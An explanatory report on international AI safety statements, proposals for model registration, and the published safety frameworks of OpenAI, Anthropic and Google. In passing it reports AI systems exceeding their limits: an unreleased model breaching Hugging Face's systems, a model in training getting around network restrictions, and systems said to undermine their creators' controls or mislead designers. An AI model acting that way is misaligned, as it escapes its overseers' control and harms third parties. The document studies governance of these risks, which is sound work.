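# Published safety frameworks and model registration in international AI statements

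## What the international statements ask developers to reveal

Since 2023, scientists, companies and governments have issued a series of international statements on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence. Most of them concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time, and the severe harms these models might cause. The harms usually listed include help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intent and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. The few companies that build frontier models know far more about them than outsiders do, so much of the international effort has gone into getting developers to reveal more.

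International statements repeatedly ask each developer to publish a safety framework and disclose what its models can do, including how they perform in tests of dangerous abilities. A safety framework sets out which severe risks the company watches for, how it measures them and what it will do when they reach set levels. Groups of scientists have also repeatedly asked for registration, in which a developer files a model, or the training run that produces it, with a government that keeps a record.

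Developers can disclose information to the public or, in confidence, to a government, and the audience affects what they can safely include. Researchers, customers and journalists can read a published framework and hold the company to it. People with bad intentions can read it too, so a detailed account of how a model performed on virology tasks, for example, belongs in a confidential channel. However, outsiders cannot tell whether the government studied or acted on confidential material. Developers write frameworks mainly for the public and would file registrations with governments, while information about capabilities can go to both.

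Registration is less restrictive than licensing, though the two are easily confused. Licensing bars a developer from training or releasing a model until a government approves it, whereas registration only requires the developer to file certain information. The developer can then proceed without waiting for a reply, and the government does not have to judge whether the model is safe. The difference narrows if the law also lets officials halt a model after it is registered, because they can use the register to find out whom to contact.

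Requirements to publish safety frameworks and register models need a cut-off, or they would apply even to student projects. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a duty applies, where training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability above which a duty or a safeguard applies. A developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, but it is only a rough guide to what the finished model will be able to do. Dangerous ability is closer to what regulators care about, but measuring it requires testing a model that already exists, at least in part.

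### Oxford, Beijing and Venice

The request for registration comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of Chinese and Western scientists. Four computer scientists started it: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) and a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

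According to Tsinghua AIR, more than twenty scientists and governance experts from China, the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and other European countries attended the first meeting, on 18–20 October 2023 at Ditchley Park near Oxford. Some of them signed a joint statement dated 31 October, the day before the first intergovernmental AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park.

In its Oxford statement, IDAIS (2023) recommended that governments make registration mandatory for the "creation, sale or use of models above a certain capability threshold", expressly including open-source copies and derivatives. Read literally, this would cover the company that trained an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, copy and modify), a second company that adapted it and a business that only ran the adapted version. The signatories did not explain how a government would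 find people running private copies.

They also wanted governments to make developers share comprehensive risk assessments and their risk-management policies with the relevant authorities. Frameworks and capability disclosure were therefore part of the scientists' programme from the start, but both were to be compulsory and directed at officials, and the scientists did not ask companies to publish anything. The signatories also wanted developers to share predictions of how their systems would behave in third-party evaluations and after deployment. An authority could later compare these predictions with what happened, and poor predictions would show how little the developer understood its own system, even if no harm followed.

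Besides registration, the Oxford signatories made a separate demand that is much closer to licensing. They said developers should convince regulators, before deployment and also during training for the most advanced models, that their systems will not cross defined red lines, meaning absolute limits on AI behaviour.

The second meeting took place in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, signed the resulting statement, as did Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they proposed five such limits. No AI system should:

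- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
- autonomously execute cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand how likely or able it is to cross any of the other lines.

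The last item directly affects disclosure because a developer can report only what it understands. If a system misled its own designers, the information the developer gave governments would be unreliable.

The Beijing statement proposes registration as a way to enforce these limits. It calls on governments to immediately introduce domestic registration for "AI models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds". Because this includes training runs, the duty to register may apply before a model exists. The compute threshold makes this possible, since nobody can test a model that has not been trained. The wording no longer mentions open-source copies and derivatives. Like the Oxford statement, the Beijing statement gives no figure for either threshold, and it does not list what a registration should contain.

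IDAIS reports that the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials and chief executives on the second day, and that the officials expressed enthusiasm. This is the organisers' own account and relates to the statement as a whole, so it is not evidence that any official accepted registration in particular.

By the third meeting, in Venice in early September 2024, the discussion had turned from what the red lines should be to how to enforce them. The Safe AI Forum, which organises the series, hosted the meeting with the Berggruen Institute. The signatories included Bengio, Yao, Hinton, Russell and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) made registration a subject for agreements between states, where before it had been a rule that each country might adopt for itself. National AI safety authorities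 would meet and commit to model registration and disclosures, incident reporting, contingency plans and tripwires, which are preset warning signs that trigger a response. An international body would ensure that states adopted these measures as a minimum, and countries that fell short could lose access to markets.

The Venice signatories also asked for research into verification methods that would one day let states check each other's "declarations of significant training runs". Without such methods, a register shared between rivals would depend on each side's good faith.

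The Venice signatories also saw companies' voluntary frameworks as something to build on. They described the existing pledges as a patchwork and wanted to replace them with a common assurance scheme. Under it, a developer whose model exceeded a set capability level would have to submit a safety case, which they defined as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the system's design is safe. States "could" also require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or deployment of these models. This would effectively be licensing, but the signatories presented it as an option, whereas they counted registration among the minimum measures every state should adopt.

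*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, an account of the Venice meeting, quotes Ya-Qin Zhang's view that many governments, including China's, had used the IDAIS statements as a reference in forming their policies. The account appears on the website of FAR.AI, the research organisation of which the Safe AI Forum was then a project. Zhang is one of the conveners and named no specific policy, so his remark is weak evidence that registration rules derive from IDAIS.

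### Shanghai and London

Registration is much less prominent after Venice. The fourth meeting, in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025, dealt with deception by AI systems and the possibility that they escape human control. The IDAIS organisers' summary sets out three calls for action, none of which mentions registration: mandatory safety evaluations and monitoring by developers, before and after deployment; verifiable global red lines, with an international body to coordinate standards; and research into systems that are safe by design.

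Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on the World AI Conference held in Shanghai that same week, lists the same three calls and also does not mention registration. Concordia AI is an AI safety organisation whose chief executive signed the statement, so the account is not independent. According to the newsletter, much of the content was familiar from earlier meetings, but the signatories now described systems that already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' controls, whereas they had previously placed most of the danger in the future.

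Neither account lists disclosure as a separate demand. Compulsory evaluations may still imply some reporting to authorities, since they would be of little use to a government if developers kept the results to themselves.

The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026. The Safe AI Forum hosted it with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The statement, which Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) reproduces in Chinese and English, includes no request for model registration or for the publication of safety frameworks.

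The London signatories proposed that authorities receive early access to systems that might give substantial help with biological weapons, so that developers would not be the only ones making the important judgements. They wanted the leading AI countries to build their own capacity to evaluate frontier systems for cyberattack and biological capabilities. They also asked governments and developers to agree on thresholds for cyber capabilities that would trigger testing before deployment and, where warranted, a delay in release. They wanted this in a legal compact because they believed voluntary commitments alone would not be enough.

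The most recent IDAIS statement, from London, gives governments no guidance on registration, but this does not mean a change of mind about it. The meeting had a narrower subject, the spread of cyberattack and biological capabilities to criminals, terrorists and lone individuals. Its signatories expected people with minimal resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. A register does little against an attacker who has already downloaded a model. The signatories stressed that open-weight releases are irreversible, which makes the weeks before a release the most valuable time to act.

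### The Seoul commitments

Publishing safety frameworks became an international commitment through a set of voluntary pledges, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The hosts announced at the summit on 21 May 2024 that sixteen organisations had agreed to them. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI of China. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to an update on the UK government's page of the same title (2024).

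The central promise was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France, which opened in February 2025. Eight numbered paragraphs, under three headings that the text calls outcomes, describe what the companies would do and explain in public:

- Outcome 1 (paragraphs I to V) concerns risk management. The companies would assess risks across a model's life, set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, describe their safeguards and decide in advance how to respond when a model reaches a threshold. They would also keep improving these methods.
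- Outcome 2 (paragraph VI) concerns accountability inside the company, including who has which responsibilities and with what resources.
- Outcome 3 (paragraphs VII and VIII) concerns transparency. The companies would report publicly on how they carry out the rest, with an exception for sensitive information, and explain what part outsiders play in assessing risks and checking that the company keeps to its framework.

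Disclosure of capabilities has a lower standing in the text. It appears outside the numbered paragraphs, in a list of current best practices that the companies affirmed, alongside investment in cybersecurity and the labelling of AI-generated images and sound. The companies promised to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do and on appropriate and inappropriate uses. Unlike the framework, this report had no deadline or prescribed content.

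Paragraph VII adds a confidential channel for detailed information that companies cannot make public. They should still share it with trusted actors, including their home governments as appropriate. A home government here means the government of the country where the organisation has its headquarters, so Mistral's would be France's and Zhipu's would be China's. Even if every signatory used the channel fully, the pledge would not give any one government a complete view of frontier AI.

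The Seoul commitments do not require developers to register models, and they set no compute threshold for deciding which models are covered. They define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This definition does not need amending as AI advances, but it leaves companies with borderline models to decide for themselves whether those models qualify.

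The table compares the wording in order of date.

| Statement | Registration | Disclosure of capabilities and risks | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Oxford, October 2023 | Mandatory for anyone who creates, sells or uses a model above a "certain capability threshold"; open-source copies and derivatives count too | Risk assessments and predictions of behaviour, to authorities | Risk-management policies, to authorities |
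| IDAIS, Beijing, March 2024 | Domestic, for "AI models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds" | No separate request, but developers must show convincingly that red lines will not be crossed | No request |
| UK and Republic of Korea governments, Seoul, May 2024 | None | "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations"; further detail to home governments | Publication by the summit in France |
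| IDAIS, Venice, September 2024 | "model registration and disclosures", through agreements between states | Part of the same agreements; safety cases for models above set capability levels | No request to publish; a common assurance scheme to build on companies' existing policies |
| IDAIS, Shanghai, July 2025 | Not in the organisers' summary | Mandatory evaluations and monitoring; no separate request for disclosure in the organisers' summary | Not in the organisers' summary |
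| Tsinghua AIR, London, April 2026 | None | Early access for authorities to systems with high biological risk | None |

Governments have been more cautious in their own statements. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union encouraged developers to be transparent about their plans for measuring and reducing harmful capabilities. This is close to the first two requests, but they did not ask for registration. The Paris statement of February 2025, which the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign, noted the voluntary commitments made at earlier summits but added no new duty to disclose or register. At New Delhi in February 2026, governments focused on access to AI and its economic benefits, and referred to voluntary safety measures by industry.

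### Why registration, and who is bound

The IDAIS Oxford statement calls for a register on the grounds that visibility into emerging risks is critical and governments currently lack it. The IDAIS Beijing statement says registration should give governments visibility into the most advanced AI within their borders, and also "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models".

The argument for visibility is that a government must know a model exists before it can ask for its test results, send evaluators or plan for its failure. The signatories gave no examples of models that officials had missed, and governments already knew about the leading developers in 2023. A register would add more for models that have not been publicly announced, such as a model still in training, one that its developer uses only inside the company, or a modified copy of a model that someone else released.

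Registration alone gives officials no power to stop a model. They would also need a law that lets them order a developer to suspend it, and a way to enforce the order. Registration helps by identifying the responsible party in advance, which would save time in an emergency. If thousands of people have already copied a model, there may be no single party to identify, which is presumably why the Oxford signatories wanted copies and derivatives registered as well.

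Under the Seoul commitments, by contrast, companies publish to show that they are keeping their promises, and the intended readers include the public. A confidential register would not serve that purpose, because outsiders could not compare a company's promises with its actions.

None of these documents has the force of law. The IDAIS statements are recommendations by individuals, addressed mainly to governments, and signatures from people at Zhipu AI, ByteDance and Anthropic do not commit their employers. Zhipu's chief executive signed a call for mandatory registration in March 2024, but the pledges the company joined in Seoul two months later do not include registration. The Seoul commitments do apply to the companies that made them, but they are voluntary and carry no penalties, and compliance has been uneven. The summit declarations express the political intentions of the governments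 that endorsed them and place no direct duty on developers. These requests become legally binding on developers only when a legislature or regulator enacts them, as some have since done for parts of them.

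## What a published safety framework commits a developer to

The Seoul commitments left each company to write its own safety framework, and their first six paragraphs outline what it should contain. Three leading developers have followed that outline quite differently. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025 and is the oldest of the three current texts. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers the models of its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, reached version 3.1 in April 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July.

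### The parts of a framework

A framework starts with a choice of risks. Paragraph I of the Seoul commitments asks companies to assess the risks of their models but lists none, so each company decides which ones count. OpenAI tracks a dangerous ability only if it passes five tests. The ability must have a plausible path to causing harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure it. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be impossible to cause with the tools of about 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI currently tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that improves itself.

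OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risks in April 2025 because it did not fit the definition of severe harm, although the company's recent models had already risen to "medium" risk in that category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Google still lists harmful manipulation, which it calls exploratory. A company can therefore drop a commitment by reclassifying a risk, but outsiders can notice the change when the framework is published.

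Paragraph II calls for risk thresholds, and OpenAI has two. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. Google's "critical capability levels" are the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path. In April 2026, Google added lower "tracked" levels for significant but less severe risks, according to an updated post (Google DeepMind, 2025).

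The Seoul text says it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is hard even when the threshold looks precise. One of Anthropic's tests for automated research is whether AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. The company has reworded the threshold twice since February 2026 and admits it has been difficult to put into practice. Under the July wording, a model would not cross this part of the threshold if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to leave the overall pace unchanged.

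Paragraph I also covers testing, asking for assessment before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. OpenAI runs automated tests before each deployment that could plausibly reach a new threshold, and can follow them with expert attacks on the model or laboratory studies. It tests a version that rarely refuses requests, and treats the results as a lower bound on what users might later get out of the model. Powerful agents used only inside the company can also fall under these rules. Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment, but repeats the assessment for later versions only if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier conclusion.

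Anthropic now organises much of its assessment around regular reports on all its deployed models. It also promises a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analysed in public. The timing matters because a test shortly before release is weak evidence of what a model could have done during months of internal use.

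Paragraph III covers how the company will keep risks within its thresholds. Developers mainly use security controls, which protect the model's parameters from theft, and deployment safeguards, such as filters and account monitoring, which make the released model harder to misuse. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Google requires an "acceptable" residual risk, and Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety. None of these phrases specifies how confident the company must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, makes this objection to OpenAI's wording and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment".

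In the strictest Seoul promise, paragraph IV, companies commit not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. OpenAI comes closest to repeating this promise by requiring a halt to further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. For misuse risks such as cyberattack, Google allows development to continue if it judges the model's parameters adequately secured, and applies its other safeguards only to external release. Anthropic promises a delay only in certain competitive situations.

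Paragraph VI calls on companies to assign responsibility for meeting these commitments. At Anthropic, one of the responsible bodies is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can appoint members of its board. The rules for changing a framework respond to the opening of the Seoul text, which says companies may change their approach if they tell the public and give their reasons.

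| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders | Internal experts, who draft the risk assessment and collect staff feedback | Internal and external experts "as needed" |
| Who decides | Company leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The "appropriate governance function" |
| Who oversees | The board's Safety and Security Committee | The board and the Trust | Unnamed corporate governance bodies |
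| How the text changes | Periodic review, with a published change log | The board approves changes after consulting the Trust; the new text appears by the day it takes effect | Review at least once a year |

Outsiders have no veto over these decisions. Anthropic can also publish a new version on the day it comes into force, so the public has no guaranteed chance to object first.

Developers can also adopt safety practices before adding them to their published frameworks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post from November 2026, describes a safety review that models must pass before moving from research to internal use and then to release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model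 learns from rewards. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this. A developer can more easily drop a practice without notice if it is described only in a blog post than if it is in a framework with a change log.

### One risk in three texts

The cyberattack category shows how much the wording matters. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is rated High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. OpenAI must then protect the model's parameters to its High security standard and have safeguards against misuse before external release. Before large-scale internal use, it must also have safeguards against the model acting against the company's intentions. This last requirement exists because a model with strong cyber abilities might be able to get around the monitoring that all the other safeguards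 depend on.

A model is Critical if, with suitable tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The framework then calls for OpenAI to halt development until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards" for this level. OpenAI sets those standards itself, so it decides when the halt ends. It must also judge whether a model is Critical, because test scores inform that decision but don't settle it.

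On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra was Critical. On 1 September, it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* while preparing a release with stronger safeguards. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached this level, but it was still drafting the new version in mid-August. By then it had also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

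The pause is only partial evidence that the halt clause works. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) links the company's tighter controls both to Astra's possible rating and to an incident in which another unreleased model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI might have paused after the incident even without the clause.

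Google has a single critical level for cyberattack. A model reaches it by giving enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", which Google does not quantify. The company also sets an alert threshold, which is meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level. An alert leads to a closer assessment and a response plan. If the model does reach the critical level, Google prepares a safety case for the remaining risk, and an internal body must accept it before external release.

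Google also recommends securing these models to a strengthened version of the second level on a scale devised by RAND, an American research institute. It considered stronger protection but decided that the harm to innovation was probably not justified, since automated defences and changes in society's behaviour could limit the damage from a stolen model. Google does not have to meet the recommended standard if it judges its existing security adequate.

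Anthropic's table of thresholds covers two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, and automated research. It has no threshold for cyberattack. Anthropic may still discuss cyberattack in its reports, because the listed threats are a minimum, but readers cannot tell from the policy how the company would respond to a given level of cyber ability. This omission does not breach the Seoul commitments, which leave the choice of severe risks to the companies.

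Anthropic is more specific about the risks it lists. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, the company promises to maintain or improve a set of protections it calls ASL-3. These include filters on the model's answers, with exemptions only for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security controls.

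### How publication is supposed to change behaviour

The frameworks are voluntary, so their effect depends largely on how other people use them. Publishing a framework could influence a developer in four ways: outsiders can compare the developer's conduct with what it wrote, its staff can appeal to the framework, rivals can copy it, and courts or regulators can hold the developer to it.

Outsiders read the texts closely. After Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, readers pointed out that its threshold for automated research could mean a doubling of either AI progress or researchers' productivity. According to Anthropic (2026), version 3.1 clarified that the threshold refers to AI progress.

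Comparing promises with conduct is harder. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company. Researchers quickly pointed out that the programme OpenAI announced in November offered much less. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four participating organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could see the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for such assessments and that it expected the relationships to deepen. In a longer comparison, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but also concluded that the programme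 offered much less than Altman had pledged.

People could check the chief executive's promise in this episode because the evaluators described their own terms. But much of what a framework promises happens inside the company, so outsiders have to rely on its reports. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed several lapses in its first year under the policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and those in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged the risk minimal. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. Some of these changes had sensible technical reasons, but they also show that a company that falls short of its framework can revise the framework to match its conduct.

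Employees are better placed to notice a broken promise, and a written policy gives them something specific to cite. OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about violations and request a summary of test results. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports, offers more than one person to receive them, and promises to protect staff from retaliation and update the board quarterly. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. Since July 2026 it has promised to give its fully unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees. Before then, all staff with regular clearance were to receive them. These provisions make it easier to object, but neither company's policy shows how often staff have used them or whether a report has changed a decision.

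There is better evidence that rivals copy each other. OpenAI acknowledges in footnotes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework influenced its five tests for choosing risks. Google cites both OpenAI and Anthropic. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, keeps an index of the companies' texts called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which makes borrowing easier. Companies that copy the form of a safeguard from each other can just as easily copy weaker terms.

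Regulators have used the frameworks mainly as models for legislation. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes them as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. In response, companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to write separate documents for legal purposes. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets the new rules, while its Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond them. A regulator may therefore find it easier to enforce the compliance document than the more ambitious voluntary one.

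The courts have yet to test clearly whether a voluntary safety framework is a binding promise. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The suit so far shows only that a state will take a developer to court over its safety record.

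### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

Anthropic's rewrite of its safety framework on 24 February 2026 is the best available test of how far a voluntary framework binds its developer. The first version, from September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 2.0, from October 2024, loosened many details but kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

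Version 3.0 dropped that general commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. Under the current text, it promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that have crossed its threshold for automated research.

In one scenario, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would then delay until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believed it had a significant lead. In the other, there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument themselves. Anthropic would then delay until it matched or exceeded their precautions. Neither promise applies if competitors are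 close behind and careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and version 3.1 made clear that it remains free to pause.

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier, which could make the world more dangerous. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It had also found lists of required safeguards too rigid for models whose abilities it could not predict.

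In place of the old commitment, Anthropic added two kinds of publication, which Anthropic (2026) presented as ways to increase transparency and accountability. One of them, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets goals for security, safeguards, policy and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). The company describes these as public goals that it will grade itself against, not as hard commitments. By April 2026 it had reported launching its planned security research projects and finishing an internal review of how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Both steps were within its own control, and the first only required starting projects, so completing them is weak evidence of whether the company will meet the harder goals.

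Risk Reports are more demanding. Every three to six months, Anthropic must describe the threats it considered, its test results, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain why it believes the benefits justify that risk. It must also report any goals it missed and any safeguards it changed. If a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk, at least one outside reviewer must assess the fuller version and publish comments. About once a year, an outside firm also checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, though not whether its decisions were safe.

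The main objection to the rewrite is that a promise to pause matters most when rivals are pressing ahead. A company loses relatively little by pausing when it has a comfortable lead or when everyone else is being careful, which are the cases where Anthropic still promises to delay. Paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments makes no exception for competition. Anthropic followed the Seoul procedure for changes by publishing the new text and its reasons, but the current policy no longer contains the unconditional promise.

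Anthropic's argument still has force, because one company's pause would not stop the others. But it is a better argument for coordination than for giving up the promise in advance, since a credible promise to pause might help persuade rivals or governments to agree on common rules. Anthropic also withdrew the promise before the scenario it feared had occurred, so nobody learned whether the company would have kept its word. The new reports give outsiders much more information about the company's work, but they put less pressure on it to stop than the promise did.

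Developers have continued to pause for their own reasons, evidently without a written duty to do so. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days in September 2026, after a model in training got around its network restrictions. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. An outsider could not have predicted either pause from the published thresholds, and has no text to cite if a developer does not pause next time.

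### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Google also let a competitor's behaviour affect their safeguards. The reason is marginal risk, the extra danger that one more model adds to what is already available. If anyone can use a rival's equally capable model with few restrictions, strict limits on a second model may do little to stop an attacker.

OpenAI has the most explicit conditions for lowering its safeguards in response to another developer. It may do so if it rigorously confirms that the other developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection, judges that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announces the change publicly. It must also remain more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim.

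Google's version is looser. When deciding whether to release a model that has reached a misuse threshold, Google can consider what other public models can do and how well protected they are. It can also accept weaker security for the model's parameters if that matches the security of similar models elsewhere. These passages don't require Google to announce that a rival's conduct affected its decision. For models that could automate AI research, Google doesn't list rivals' safeguards among the factors for deployment, but it can still accept weaker security on the same condition.

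Anthropic can likewise justify going ahead partly by arguing that competitors pose similar risks. If it does so when the overall risk from the industry's models is high, it must publish an analysis of how its abilities and safeguards compare with theirs and how much the comparison mattered to its decision. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Trust must approve the report as well as the chief executive. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total. This promise matters because every company could truthfully say that its own model makes little difference while the combined danger kept growing.

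Such clauses may make sense for a single release, but they weaken the frameworks as a group. Even OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the other developer would allow its safeguards to fall to just above the weakest in the industry. If several companies followed the same rule, their safeguards would all end up near that level. Companies would also struggle to compare safeguards fairly, because they know much less about a rival's than about their own and have a commercial interest in judging the rival's weak.

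OpenAI has since argued for common standards so that careful companies would not fall behind. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a proposal in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of shared capability thresholds. They pointed out that OpenAI had accepted a competitive disadvantage when it paused in September. According to InfoCom, it paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, and the proposal does not settle how the thresholds would be enforced or what part governments would play.

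## Which companies published a framework, and how good the frameworks are

The sixteen companies that made the Seoul commitments had until the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025, to publish a safety framework. Ten of them have published one, as have two of the four companies that joined later. Half of the twelve frameworks lacked at least part of the central promise, to halt when risks cannot be kept within limits. Outside graders have found most of the frameworks vague.

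### Who published

In September 2024, four months after the Seoul summit, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four companies with a framework, namely Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic, a coding-model start-up that had not yet joined the commitments. MLex (2025) reported that Magic signed on 7 February 2025, along with the chipmaker NVIDIA and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI. That made twenty signatories, three days before the deadline.

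A list that METR compiled soon afterwards shows eleven companies with a framework, though xAI's was only a draft. Seven had none. METR did not count the documents of the other two signatories. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices without a plan for severe risks, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on devices. The deadline seems to have prompted willing companies to publish, since seven of the eleven frameworks appeared between September 2024 and the first weeks after the deadline.

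Few new frameworks followed. NVIDIA published one later in 2025 and xAI replaced its draft in August, which brought the total to twelve in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison updated that December. The Australian government's *Second key update* (2025), a page on the findings of the International AI Safety Report, gives the same number and describes implementation as mixed.

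The most recent check on the largest developers is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks. It uses evidence up to 3 June and covers nine companies, seven of which had signed the Seoul commitments. Two of those seven, Mistral and Zhipu (now trading as Z.ai), still had no framework.

| Signatory | Document | Latest reported position |
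|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Version 2, April 2025; rewrite under way in August 2026 |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | Version 2, April 2026 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | August 2025 version, still current in June 2026 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Published, December 2025 |
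| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Published, December 2025 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | Published, December 2025 |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | Published, December 2025 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | Published, December 2025 |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | Published, December 2025 |
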